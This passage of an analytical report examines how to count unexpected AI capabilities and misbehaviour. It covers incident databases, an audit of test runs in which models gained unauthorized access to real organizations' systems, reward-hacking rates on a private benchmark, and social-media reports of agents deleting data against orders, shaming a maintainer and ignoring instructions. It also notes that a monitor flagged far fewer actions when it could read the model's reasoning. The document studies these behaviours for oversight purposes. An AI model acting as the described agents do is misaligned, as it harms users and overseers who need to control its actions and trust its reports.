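- Web traffic shows how users divide among chatbots, the US share of users held steady, and user numbers grew in a straight line between the known dates.
- Conversations with teenagers and adults are equivalent.

Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to. If the true share of users was 0.3% in both years, all the totals would double but the rates would stay the same. The assumption about other chatbots also matters less because ChatGPT had at least about 60% of the traffic throughout. Even if every other chatbot had responded badly 60% of the time in both years, the overall rate for 2025 would have been at most 44%, still well below 60%.

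The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's tests, which used what OpenAI called "challenging" conversations. A model may do better or worse in ordinary ones, so the result could be wrong if the tests don't reflect real conversations.

Mengesha and colleagues allowed for an error of up to a factor of 2 in each harm total and 1.5 in each exposure total. A simulation then gave a 59% chance that exposure rose while the rate fell, a 10% chance that both rose, and a 32% chance that the trends were too flat to classify. The simulation probably overstates one source of doubt because it treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the bad-response rate, so most errors in exposure would cancel out.

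A rate like this still doesn't count surprises. A developer who had forecast a 33% bad-response rate for 2025 would have been exactly right, even though the total rose by 1.6 million.

The same method is much less reliable when the analyst lumps many kinds of harm together. For *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built one index of AI incidents and another of AI use. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew to 3.8 times its original level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The size of the fall depends on which measure of incidents is compared with which measure of use. Entries in the AI Incident Database fell by 91% relative to company spending on access to AI models. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports fell by about 12% relative to daily ChatGPT messages, though that comparison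 covers only 2024 to 2025.

Every usage measure is biased in some way. User counts don't reflect how much each person uses a model, and token counts rise when models reason for longer, even if people ask the same questions. Trout and colleagues suspect that news-based databases have been missing a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine. If the probability of an incident being reported fell by 80% over the period, that alone would explain the whole decline.

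### Anthropic's audit

A developer with full records of its own tests can count the opportunities directly. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records of hacking tests for runs in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists six affected runs, from three incidents, among the 141,006 reviewed. That is about 4 affected runs per 100,000.

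An ordinary list of incidents can't provide a denominator, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing happened. For instance, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports about AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Those reports could have come from a million tasks or ten billion.

The figure of 4 per 100,000 still deserves little weight. With only six affected runs, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000, even if the runs were independent. They were not independent, because four of the six were repeats of one test and affected the same organization, and all six took place in environments built by one outside partner, Irregular, and shared a set-up mistake. If only 5,000 of the 141,006 runs had used that partner's environments, the rate would have been 120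 per 100,000 there and zero everywhere else. An average over all the runs would then describe neither group and would be a poor guide to a new test by a different partner.

The first search was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a set of transcripts (the written records of runs), which it found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the number of affected runs to seven. Including the seventh run in the rate would require adding the missed set to the denominator of 141,006, but Anthropic did not give the set's size.

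Anthropic then searched far more widely. Its own account confirms the number in the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A first pass over roughly 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. There are now three possible rates:

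| Denominator | Affected runs | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the first audit | 6 of 141,006 | 4.3 |
| Transcripts that Claude reviewed | 7 of 9.2 million | 0.08 |
| All transcripts searched | 7 of 481 million | 0.0015 |

The last rate is almost 3,000 times lower than the first, but the models had not become any safer. Anthropic deliberately searched a wide range of transcripts, including training runs, the logs of subagents (helpers to which a model hands part of its work) and many tests unrelated to hacking. Many of these transcripts offered little opportunity for this kind of incident, and one run can produce several transcripts. The wide search is useful evidence that few similar incidents remain undiscovered, but 481 million is nearly meaningless as a denominator.

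Even a search of every transcript can miss cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the most serious of the four incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The wide search also used a model to read transcripts, so it may have the same weakness, although it did find the known cases.

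Anthropic also changed its mind about the numerator. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment, having concluded after further experiments that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A compiler applying the rule for mixed cases might have filed all three incidents under "neither" in July, as accidents of the set-up, and then had to move them to "behavior" in September. Even on the list of surprises in testing, the incidents are surprising partly because of their severity. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same conduct in earlier system cards, but its checks before release had given it no indication of anything this severe.

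### Prompted search

Anthropic looked for these incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face event on July 21. It began its review on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day. Some of the runs dated back to April, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might well have gone unrecorded.

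This is a prompted search, in which people look for past cases because another case has become public. Such searches are good for safety, and Anthropic urged other developers to do them too. But they distort comparisons between capability and behavioral surprises, because people search for more of whatever has just made the news. Suppose there are 100 surprises of each kind and routine checks find 5 of each. A famous behavioral case then prompts searches that find 30 more behavioral surprises. The list now has 35 behavioral surprises and 5 capability surprises, although the two kinds are equally common.

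A prompted search also clusters the dates of disclosure. Anthropic's incidents happened between January and July but entered the record between July and September, so a chart by disclosure date would show a sudden rise in incidents that summer. The compiler should record when each case occurred, when it was disclosed, and what led to its discovery. Comparing only cases found through routine checks removes much of the distortion but leaves a smaller sample. Searching equally hard for capability surprises would be better but more expensive. For example, older models could be given large computing budgets to retry tasks that their system cards had described as beyond them.

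The bias is much smaller if the searcher reports a rate over a complete set of runs. The news prompted Anthropic to open its records, but it could not change how many of the 141,006 runs contained an incident. It did affect which company searched and what it searched for. The Next Web notes that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident. A developer that never searches can therefore have a shorter list of incidents than one that does.

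One company's audit also doesn't cover every incident involving its models. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a UK safety evaluation in which agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorized actions online. Anthropic's September count leaves out the incident that AISI reported from its tests of Mythos 5. Anyone compiling a total for all Claude models would have to add that incident, and would also need the number of AISI's test runs to calculate a rate.

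### Test scenarios and real use

Deliberate tests can produce rates thousands of times higher than an audit does. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, the model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. That is nearly 20,000 times the rate in the first audit, which covered several models in many situations. The two numbers are compatible because

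rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

The simulation measures only the second factor. Anthropic wrote that it did not know how often such conditions arise in use, and that its automated tester tried to draw out bad behavior, which probably raised the rate.

Gray Swan's tracker applies the same idea to many models. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to get a good score instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test puts 20 models through 25 scenarios, and the published rate is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon,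 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20.

Unlike a collection of complaints, this tally includes the runs in which the agent behaved well, and every model is tested in the same situations. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. But the samples are small. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% around Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1%, so small gaps between models mean little. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to developers.

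The rates do not apply to real use, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and weighted them equally. If an agent cheats in 20% of runs that offer a tempting shortcut, but only 1 in 500 real jobs offers one, it would cheat in 0.04% of real jobs. For a customer whose jobs are often impossible to complete honestly, the rate could be higher than in the test. Rates for real use have to be calculated from production data, as OpenAI's production rates are (see the section on making forecasts before release).

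The choice of denominator matters even within a single test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating when the prompt did not forbid it. The models passed 41.5% of the runs but only 26.1% honestly, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with two earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The 0.3% is better compared with the 15%, since both divide by all runs. The gap is still very large. Differences in the exercises, the models and the thoroughness of the search may explain some of it, since Kouremetis audited each of the 1,518 runs individually.

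Gray Swan's test is useful for counting surprises mainly because it runs a fixed set of scenarios on 20 models from competing developers. If each developer had published a forecast of its model's score before release, a reviewer could count how many of the 20 forecasts were wrong. A matching set of capability tests, with forecasts for the same 20 models, would give the count of capability surprises the same denominator.

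## Collecting behavioral cases from incident databases and public posts

Unlike Gray Swan, someone compiling cases from ordinary use has no complete record of runs and must rely on what other people noticed and reported. News-based incident databases and social media supply thousands of these cases, nearly all about harm or misconduct.

### From event to entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event has to pass before it appears in a public database:

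1. Detection: the harm is of a kind that somebody can notice.
2. Attribution: somebody recognizes it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Suppose a chatbot gives an American user a shocking reply. The user sees it immediately, knows that an AI wrote it, and posts a screenshot. The post spreads, newspapers write about it, the company issues a statement, and a volunteer submits one of the articles to a database.

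A lender in a country where few people speak English uses a model that gives lower credit scores to people from certain postcodes. Each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and may not know that the lender used a model. Nobody can afford to sue, and no journalist investigates. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern.

Here are some invented pass rates for the two kinds of event. Each is the share of the cases reaching a stage that get through it:

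| Stage | Shocking chatbot reply | Slow, diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 60% |
| Attribution | 95% | 50% |
| Recording | 90% | 60% |
| Disclosure | 60% | 30% |
| Capture | 50% | 30% |
| Scope | 90% | 70% |
| All six, multiplied | 20.8% | 1.1% |

The bottom row is the reporting probability. The chatbot reply is at most twice as likely as the slow harm to pass any one stage, but it is 18 times as likely to reach the database. If there were 1,000 events of each kind, the database would contain about 208 shocking replies and 11 slow harms. Improving a single stage wouldn't help much. If every slow harm left a lasting record, the chance of one reaching the database would rise only from 1.1% to 1.9%.

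Deception is especially hard to count, because users can report only the lies they catch. Reported deceptions therefore include only those that failed or that the model later admitted.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers to submit links, mostly to news articles but also to academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Human editors sort these into incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the AIID had 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of these (84%), and an unknown number of anonymous people had sent the other 934.

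Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that most named contributors had submitted a single report, while a handful had submitted hundreds. The most active were current or former editors of the database. Most contributors come across an article and submit it, though some use keyword alerts or search in other languages.

The contents therefore partly reflect what a few people read and care about. For example, Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They warned that this cluster could result from sampling, because a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports.

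The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the collection as representative of "public incidents" rather than of all known incidents. To build it, a research assistant started with two people's lists of links, used them to find search terms, and read relevant results from the first three pages of Google. The assistant left out some results because they were hypothetical or academic or involved no real harm.

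In the version of the AIID that Richards and colleagues studied, each incident has between 1 and 58 reports, about five on average. This number is not a measure of how much attention an incident received. If it were, a compiler could guess that the database was unlikely to miss an incident with 58 reports but might easily miss an incident with one, and could correct the counts accordingly.

The number of reports listed for an incident depends heavily on the submitter's effort. Richards and colleagues found that a single prolific submitter often supplies many of an incident's reports. One submitter described stopping when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when time ran out. An incident with three reports may therefore have been covered by three articles worldwide or by 300.

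Entries in the AIID also rarely help establish what the developer expected before release, so a compiler who finds a promising case there still has to look elsewhere for that information. Since 2023 the editors have tagged reports as containing an official response from the company responsible. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 tagged reports and concluded that 97% did not meet the database's definition of a response. Many instead recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or lawmakers.

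### The OECD monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger and more automated collection. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, it contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that seem to describe the same event. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. It then classifies the individual articles, and each event gets the label given to the majority of its articles. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar entries to determine whether to merge them.

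The system collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that it is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. News about an incident often continues for months or years. A death may produce one burst of articles when a newspaper first reports it, another when the family sues, and a third when the company settles. Unless the merging step links these articles, the monitor will list the death as three incidents.

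Incident databases can also undercount. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry for a news story about more than 300 cases, which a British monitoring project had collected in one month. The number of events per entry can therefore range from one third to more than 300.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases of bad chatbot responses about suicide or self-harm. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and stories about general patterns, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

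Of the AIID's 12 matching entries for 2025, six described individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were stories about wider patterns. Two of the pattern stories accounted for nearly all of the conversations that the 12 entries represented.

The choice of database can therefore determine the result. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor's machine-sorted news, 141 from the AIAAIC database and 47 from the AIID. The OECD monitor supplied 24 times as many as the AIID, although it had only about six times as many incidents in total. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) left the OECD monitor out because it is automated and defines incidents more broadly.

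### Why harmless abilities are missing

The AIID records only harm or near harm, and the OECD's definition of an incident also requires harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. Both therefore exclude capability surprises that cause no harm or near harm, even if many newspapers report them.

Unlike ordinary underreporting, excluding harmless cases from a database gives them a reporting probability of zero, so no correction can recover them. The database would contain the same entries whether there had been five harmless underestimates of AI capability or 5,000.

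Incident databases do include some capability surprises. Unexpected hacking ability could qualify as a hazard in the OECD monitor because it could plausibly lead to harm. Overestimates of capability qualify when the failure hurts somebody. Jiao and colleagues describe a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed the student. If the seller had claimed that the system could reliably tell the difference, this would be an overestimate. The databases therefore favor harmful overestimates over harmless underestimates, which makes them a poor guide even to how often developers make each kind of error.

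The definitions also exclude pleasant behavioral surprises. Li and colleagues add that because the AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, the databases are unlikely to include harms that accumulate gradually, such as a decline in people's critical thinking.

Many recorded incidents are neither capability surprises nor behavioral surprises. Richards and colleagues found 44 attempted or successful scams, almost all involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). In one, scammers posing as Brad Pitt persuaded a French woman to send them $850,000. The scammers misused software that probably worked as its makers expected.

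Such cases also distort percentages. An MIT tracker, which uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents, shows that the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of all reported incidents, which could lower that share without any drop in capability failures. If a database goes from 50 capability failures among 100 incidents to 50 among 200, the share halves although the number is unchanged. The fall is therefore weak evidence that developers have stopped overestimating their models. MIT warns that the trends are only indicative. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, likewise describes its results as patterns in media coverage.

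### Searching public posts

Much misconduct by AI never makes the news. If a programming assistant deletes files and lies about it, the user may post a screenshot, but newspapers will seldom report it. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for such cases. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and AISI funded the project.

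They define "scheming" as an AI covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of its users or developers. They also counted "scheming-related" conduct that was either covert or in conflict with those goals, but not both, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Their search covered October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation.

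| Step | Remaining | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed a quick screening by a cheap model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts with credible evidence, according to a stronger model | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 | 78% |

The stronger model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored each post from 0 to 9. A post needed at least 5 to count:

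| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Irrelevant, or clearly an ordinary error or human misuse | Excluded |
| 2 | A claim without evidence | Excluded |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is at least as plausible | Excluded |
| 4 | Unusual conduct with evidence, but innocent explanations remain plausible | Excluded |
| 5 | Clear evidence, and misconduct is the likelier explanation, but the evidence is partial, the conduct minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
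| 6 | Strong evidence of limited misconduct | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of serious or concealed misconduct | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe or more clearly strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert misconduct | 0 |

The only incident with a score of 8 involved an AI agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which included no explicit request for anything like this.

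Almost three quarters of the incidents (516 of 698) have the lowest qualifying score. Raising the threshold by one point would leave 182, so the total depends heavily on how well the model distinguishes a 4 from a 5.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts. Two human experts scored the posts independently, with a kappa of 0.70, and then settled on a consensus score for each. Claude Opus 4.6 showed good agreement with that consensus, with a kappa of 0.77, and was highly consistent when it scored the same posts again.

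However, the researchers used a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. That is sensible for judging the scale as a whole, but it gives little weight to confusion between 4 and 5, which decides whether a case counts. The 0.77 is also probably a little high, because the researchers tried nine models on these posts and picked the best.

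A bigger problem is that genuine cases are rare. Claude accepted 895 of 183,420 posts. If it wrongly accepted 0.2% of the unsuitable ones, about 365 of the 895 (41%) would be false alarms. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. The researchers tried to keep the rate down by telling Claude to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error unless the evidence suggested otherwise.

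Merging duplicates was also difficult. One event, in which an agent deleted hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Without merging, it would have looked like many separate incidents. The researchers' software first grouped posts with similar wording, then combined groups that mentioned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. This sometimes merged incidents that were actually separate, including six cases in which Claude had deleted different users' data.

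The researchers, with help from Claude, reviewed every group of three or more posts and split that one into six incidents. They also split five posts about the programming tool Replit into five incidents, although in their notes they describe two of these as later reports of events already on the list. These errors are small compared with the total of 698, but they show that even a careful count is approximate.

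Some of the cases may not be misconduct. In one, a user told Google's programming agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs. The agent may simply have misunderstood. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that limited ability could explain several of the most harmful cases. If a developer had stated that its agent could manage files reliably, such a case would be an overestimate of capability, and a compiler who counted all 698 incidents as behavioral surprises would misclassify it.

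### What explains the fivefold rise?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, 4.9 times as many. To check whether people were just talking more about AI misconduct, they compared this rise with the number of posts that passed the first screening, which grew by a factor of only 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449. Posts that combined AI with any negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3.

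The share of screened posts that yielded an incident almost tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, whereas it should have stayed roughly constant if general chatter had driven the increase in incidents. The upward trend also remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the volume of posts. A constant rate of false alarms would not explain the increase either, because false alarms would have risen only 1.7-fold, in line with the number of screened posts.

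But the screened posts are a good baseline only if their mix stayed the same. Suppose that some come from ordinary chatbot users, who mostly complain about odd answers, and others from programmers, who use agents and can post a screenshot of every command. One in 1,000 posts by ordinary users yields an incident, compared with 35 in 1,000 by programmers. These rates never change, but programmers post more:

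| | Posts, first month | Incidents, first month | Posts, last month | Incidents, last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 30,000 | 30 | 45,000 | 45 |
| Programmers | 1,000 | 35 | 7,800 | 273 |
| Total | 31,000 | 65 | 52,800 | 318 |

Posts increase by a factor of 1.7 and incidents by a factor of 4.9, as in the study, even though neither group's posts have become more likely to contain an incident.

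This could happen even if the models' conduct had not declined. Programmers might be using agents nearly eight times as much, which would mean more incidents but no more per task. Or they might have become more willing to post about problems that were always there, so that only the reporting has changed. We cannot use the baseline to distinguish either possibility from a real decline in conduct.

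Growth in the use of agents probably explains much of the rise. OpenClaw, a popular open-source system for running agents, launched during the study period, as did several models designed for long programming jobs. An agent with access to someone's files and email can do things that a chatbot can't, and it leaves better evidence. But only a very large increase in use would explain the whole rise, and new models may also have been more likely to ignore instructions.

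Changes in who posts, and why, may also have contributed. The matplotlib dispute and the email deletion both happened in the last month of the study. Once such stories spread, people learn that a screenshot of a misbehaving agent attracts attention. As in a prompted search, thousands of users may then look for cases and post ones they would previously have ignored.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They list wider use, more capable models, changed reporting and changed propensities as possible causes, and say that their method cannot reliably track propensity. The very small p-values in their tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the rise, but do not distinguish among these causes.

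A better baseline would come from the same people and require the same kind of evidence. For example, researchers could count posts with screenshots of agents making ordinary mistakes, such as writing code that doesn't run. If those posts also rose about fivefold, wider use or more posting would be enough to explain the trend. Researchers could also follow a fixed group of accounts that were already posting about agents in October. This would remove the effect of new arrivals, but not the effect of the same people using agents more.

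Later figures suggest that the growth was not steady. The think tank has continued the monitoring as the Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported that the observatory logged more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presented the same figures as a record.

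If the method stayed the same, July had roughly as many cases as the 32 days to March 12, and June had about half as many. Headlines saying that cases had doubled since June or had not grown since March could therefore both be accurate. The study had estimated growth of about 47% a month, which would have meant more than 1,500 cases in July. The count may have fallen short of that because people tired of posting, the agents improved, or the Observatory changed its methods.

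### Using these cases in a comparison

Databases and posts are most useful for showing that a behavior occurs at all. Laboratory tests of scheming often face the objection that researchers contrived the situation. The matplotlib case is hard to dismiss that way, because nobody was running an experiment and the owner published the instructions. A single well-documented case is enough to refute a developer's claim that its model never does something, however biased the rest of the collection is.

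The collections can also provide a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types. Shaffer Shane and colleagues support the point about missing cases, since they found that the AIID contained only a small fraction of their incidents. (Overlaps between lists can also help to estimate how many cases are on neither, as the section on correcting the counts explains.)

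However, the number of surprises may be lower than the minimum number of incidents. The six cases of Claude deleting data may count as one surprise or none, depending on what the system card had stated.

Reported cases can suggest what to test next. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found examples of models that treated a real conversation as a test and adjusted their answers. Researchers could vary how artificial a task looks and measure whether a model acts more recklessly when it treats the task as a test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found programming agents that kept releasing code after users had forbidden it, which might mean that training had given the agents something like a goal of finishing code. A controlled test could distinguish such a goal from simple forgetfulness.

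Neither the 698 incidents from X nor the 44 in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provide a rate, because both counts lack a denominator.

These sources also can't show whether capability surprises or behavioral surprises are more common. The researchers searched X for misconduct, and their scoring rules gave a zero to general excitement about AI. Their search terms included words such as "unbelievable", so the 3.4 million posts may well include people marveling at an ability that the developer had not mentioned, but the researchers designed the later steps to discard those posts. Searching the same posts again with scoring rules written for unexpected abilities would make the comparison less lopsided, though it would still miss any ability that takes expert effort to bring out.

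Suppose someone compiling cases checks all 698 incidents against system cards and finds 50 behavioral surprises. The search would establish that there were at least 50 behavioral surprises and at least zero capability surprises, so either kind could still be more common.

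## Finding capability underestimates, which often surface late

Public posts can reveal only the abilities that some user has already brought out. To find the others, somebody has to go back to a model that failed a test and try harder to get it to pass.

### Why a missed ability stays missed

A model that fails a test has failed only with a particular prompt, set of tools and computing budget. Even for that set-up, a few failures prove little. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about one time in 20.

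AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarizes a checklist for the institute's own testers and lists ways to get more out of a model. Testers can write prompts that break a task into steps, give the model a command line, or generate many answers and keep the best. They can also build a scaffold, software that runs the model in a loop and feeds the results back to it. AISI cites research suggesting that such techniques can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The checklist also includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing obvious failures and reporting the attempts that didn't help.

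A developer can follow the whole checklist and still miss an ability, because outsiders keep building better scaffolds and training models further after release. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies should test versions of their models trained specifically for dangerous tasks. At the time of the post, only OpenAI had committed to this, and there was limited public evidence that it had followed through.

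Thorough testing also costs money. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, running 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $5,000 per model. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before.

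Small token budgets mostly cut off long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. A tester with a fixed budget may therefore measure short tasks well but record long ones as beyond the model.

Users seldom correct such errors. Someone whose files an agent has deleted has a grievance and a screenshot. Someone who gets a poor answer usually concludes that the model can't do the job and moves on, without learning that another set-up would have worked. When somebody does find the ability, it is good news. For example, the post that more than doubled one model's score on a test of scientific work has the title *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Its text openly discusses the earlier underestimate,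 but a compiler who searched only for words like "error" or "failure" might never open it. (Developers have their own reasons to announce or withhold such revisions, as the section on system cards explains.)

### Was the ability there at release?

Suppose a developer writes in January that its model cannot find a certain kind of software flaw, and in September someone uses the model to find one. This could have happened in three ways.

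The testers missed an ability the model already had, perhaps because they stopped at 2 million tokens when the task needed 20 million. They misjudged the model before release, so this case belongs in the count.

Sometimes a capability surfaces late because somebody added it later. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe several ways to add abilities without a better underlying model: spending more computing power on each task, building new tools and scaffolds, training the model for a narrow use, or combining it with restricted assets such as classified data. If extra computing power reveals an ability, the developer usually missed it, since they could have bought the same computing power. An ability that depends on classified data was not missed, because the developer had no way to test with that data. Scaffolds are harder to classify, because one published in August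 may consist entirely of parts that were available in January.

**A user applied a known ability to a harder task.** For example, the developer may have reported that the model finds flaws in small programs, and a user then ran it on a large one. Epoch AI viewed the Hugging Face attack similarly, arguing that tests had already shown the necessary skill. Such a case is a misjudgment only if the developer had stated a limit that the new use exceeded.

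A re-test can distinguish abilities that a model's first testers missed from abilities added later. The tester uses the original version of the model, only tools that existed at its release, and a budget that a serious tester could have afforded then. If the model succeeds, its first testers missed the ability, though not necessarily through carelessness. For example, step-by-step prompting required only a few extra words, so anyone could have used it when GPT-3 came out, but nobody knew to try it.

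Capabilities that appear after further training need a different check. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" only for training that makes a model more reliable at things already within its reach, not training that extends its reach. A tester can roughly check whether a task was already within reach by giving the version from before that training many attempts. If that version succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average, 3,000 tries have a 95% chance of showing at least one success. But it's a matter of judgment whether a success rate of one in a million would count as an ability.

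Whether an added ability proves the developer wrong depends on what the developer claimed. Reporting that a model failed a test is not a prediction about how it will do with later tools, but some developers do make such predictions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework with a "safety buffer", which the reviewers took to be an allowance for later improvements. If a new tool carried the model past the buffer, that would show the developer had allowed too little. The reviewers wanted more detail on how the developer had sized the buffer, and the claim can't be checked unless that size is stated.

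Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. An answer might be that a team with $50,000 and six months could not get it to do a certain job. That claim also covers tools that appear later, and another team can test it.

A better score from a newer model fits none of these categories. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking skill from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The November estimate was too slow as a forecast of progress, but the revision doesn't show that any one model had hidden abilities.

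### How much a small budget hides

AISI researchers have measured how much performance testers miss by stopping early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks and added earlier data from two hacking tests. Each model got ten runs at every task in the five benchmarks, with compute budgets far above the usual ones. In each run, the model could submit an answer, then improve it or try something else, up to 999 times. In half of the runs, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right.

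The researchers then compared each model's score at the full budget with its score at the point where a typical published evaluation would have stopped:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Full budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
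| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Testing at the usual token budget underestimated capability a lot on two benchmarks and very little on the others. On HealthBench, using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because the comparison starts from the largest budgets in common use. When AISI started from a budget of 1 million tokens instead and raised it to 10 million, performance on the software benchmarks rose by about 25%. The amount of capability a re-test reveals therefore depends on the budget used in the earlier test.

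The scoring was generous, because one correct submission was enough even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't provide that feedback. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, and the gain there varied greatly between models. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately used simple methods, so a determined team might get larger gains.

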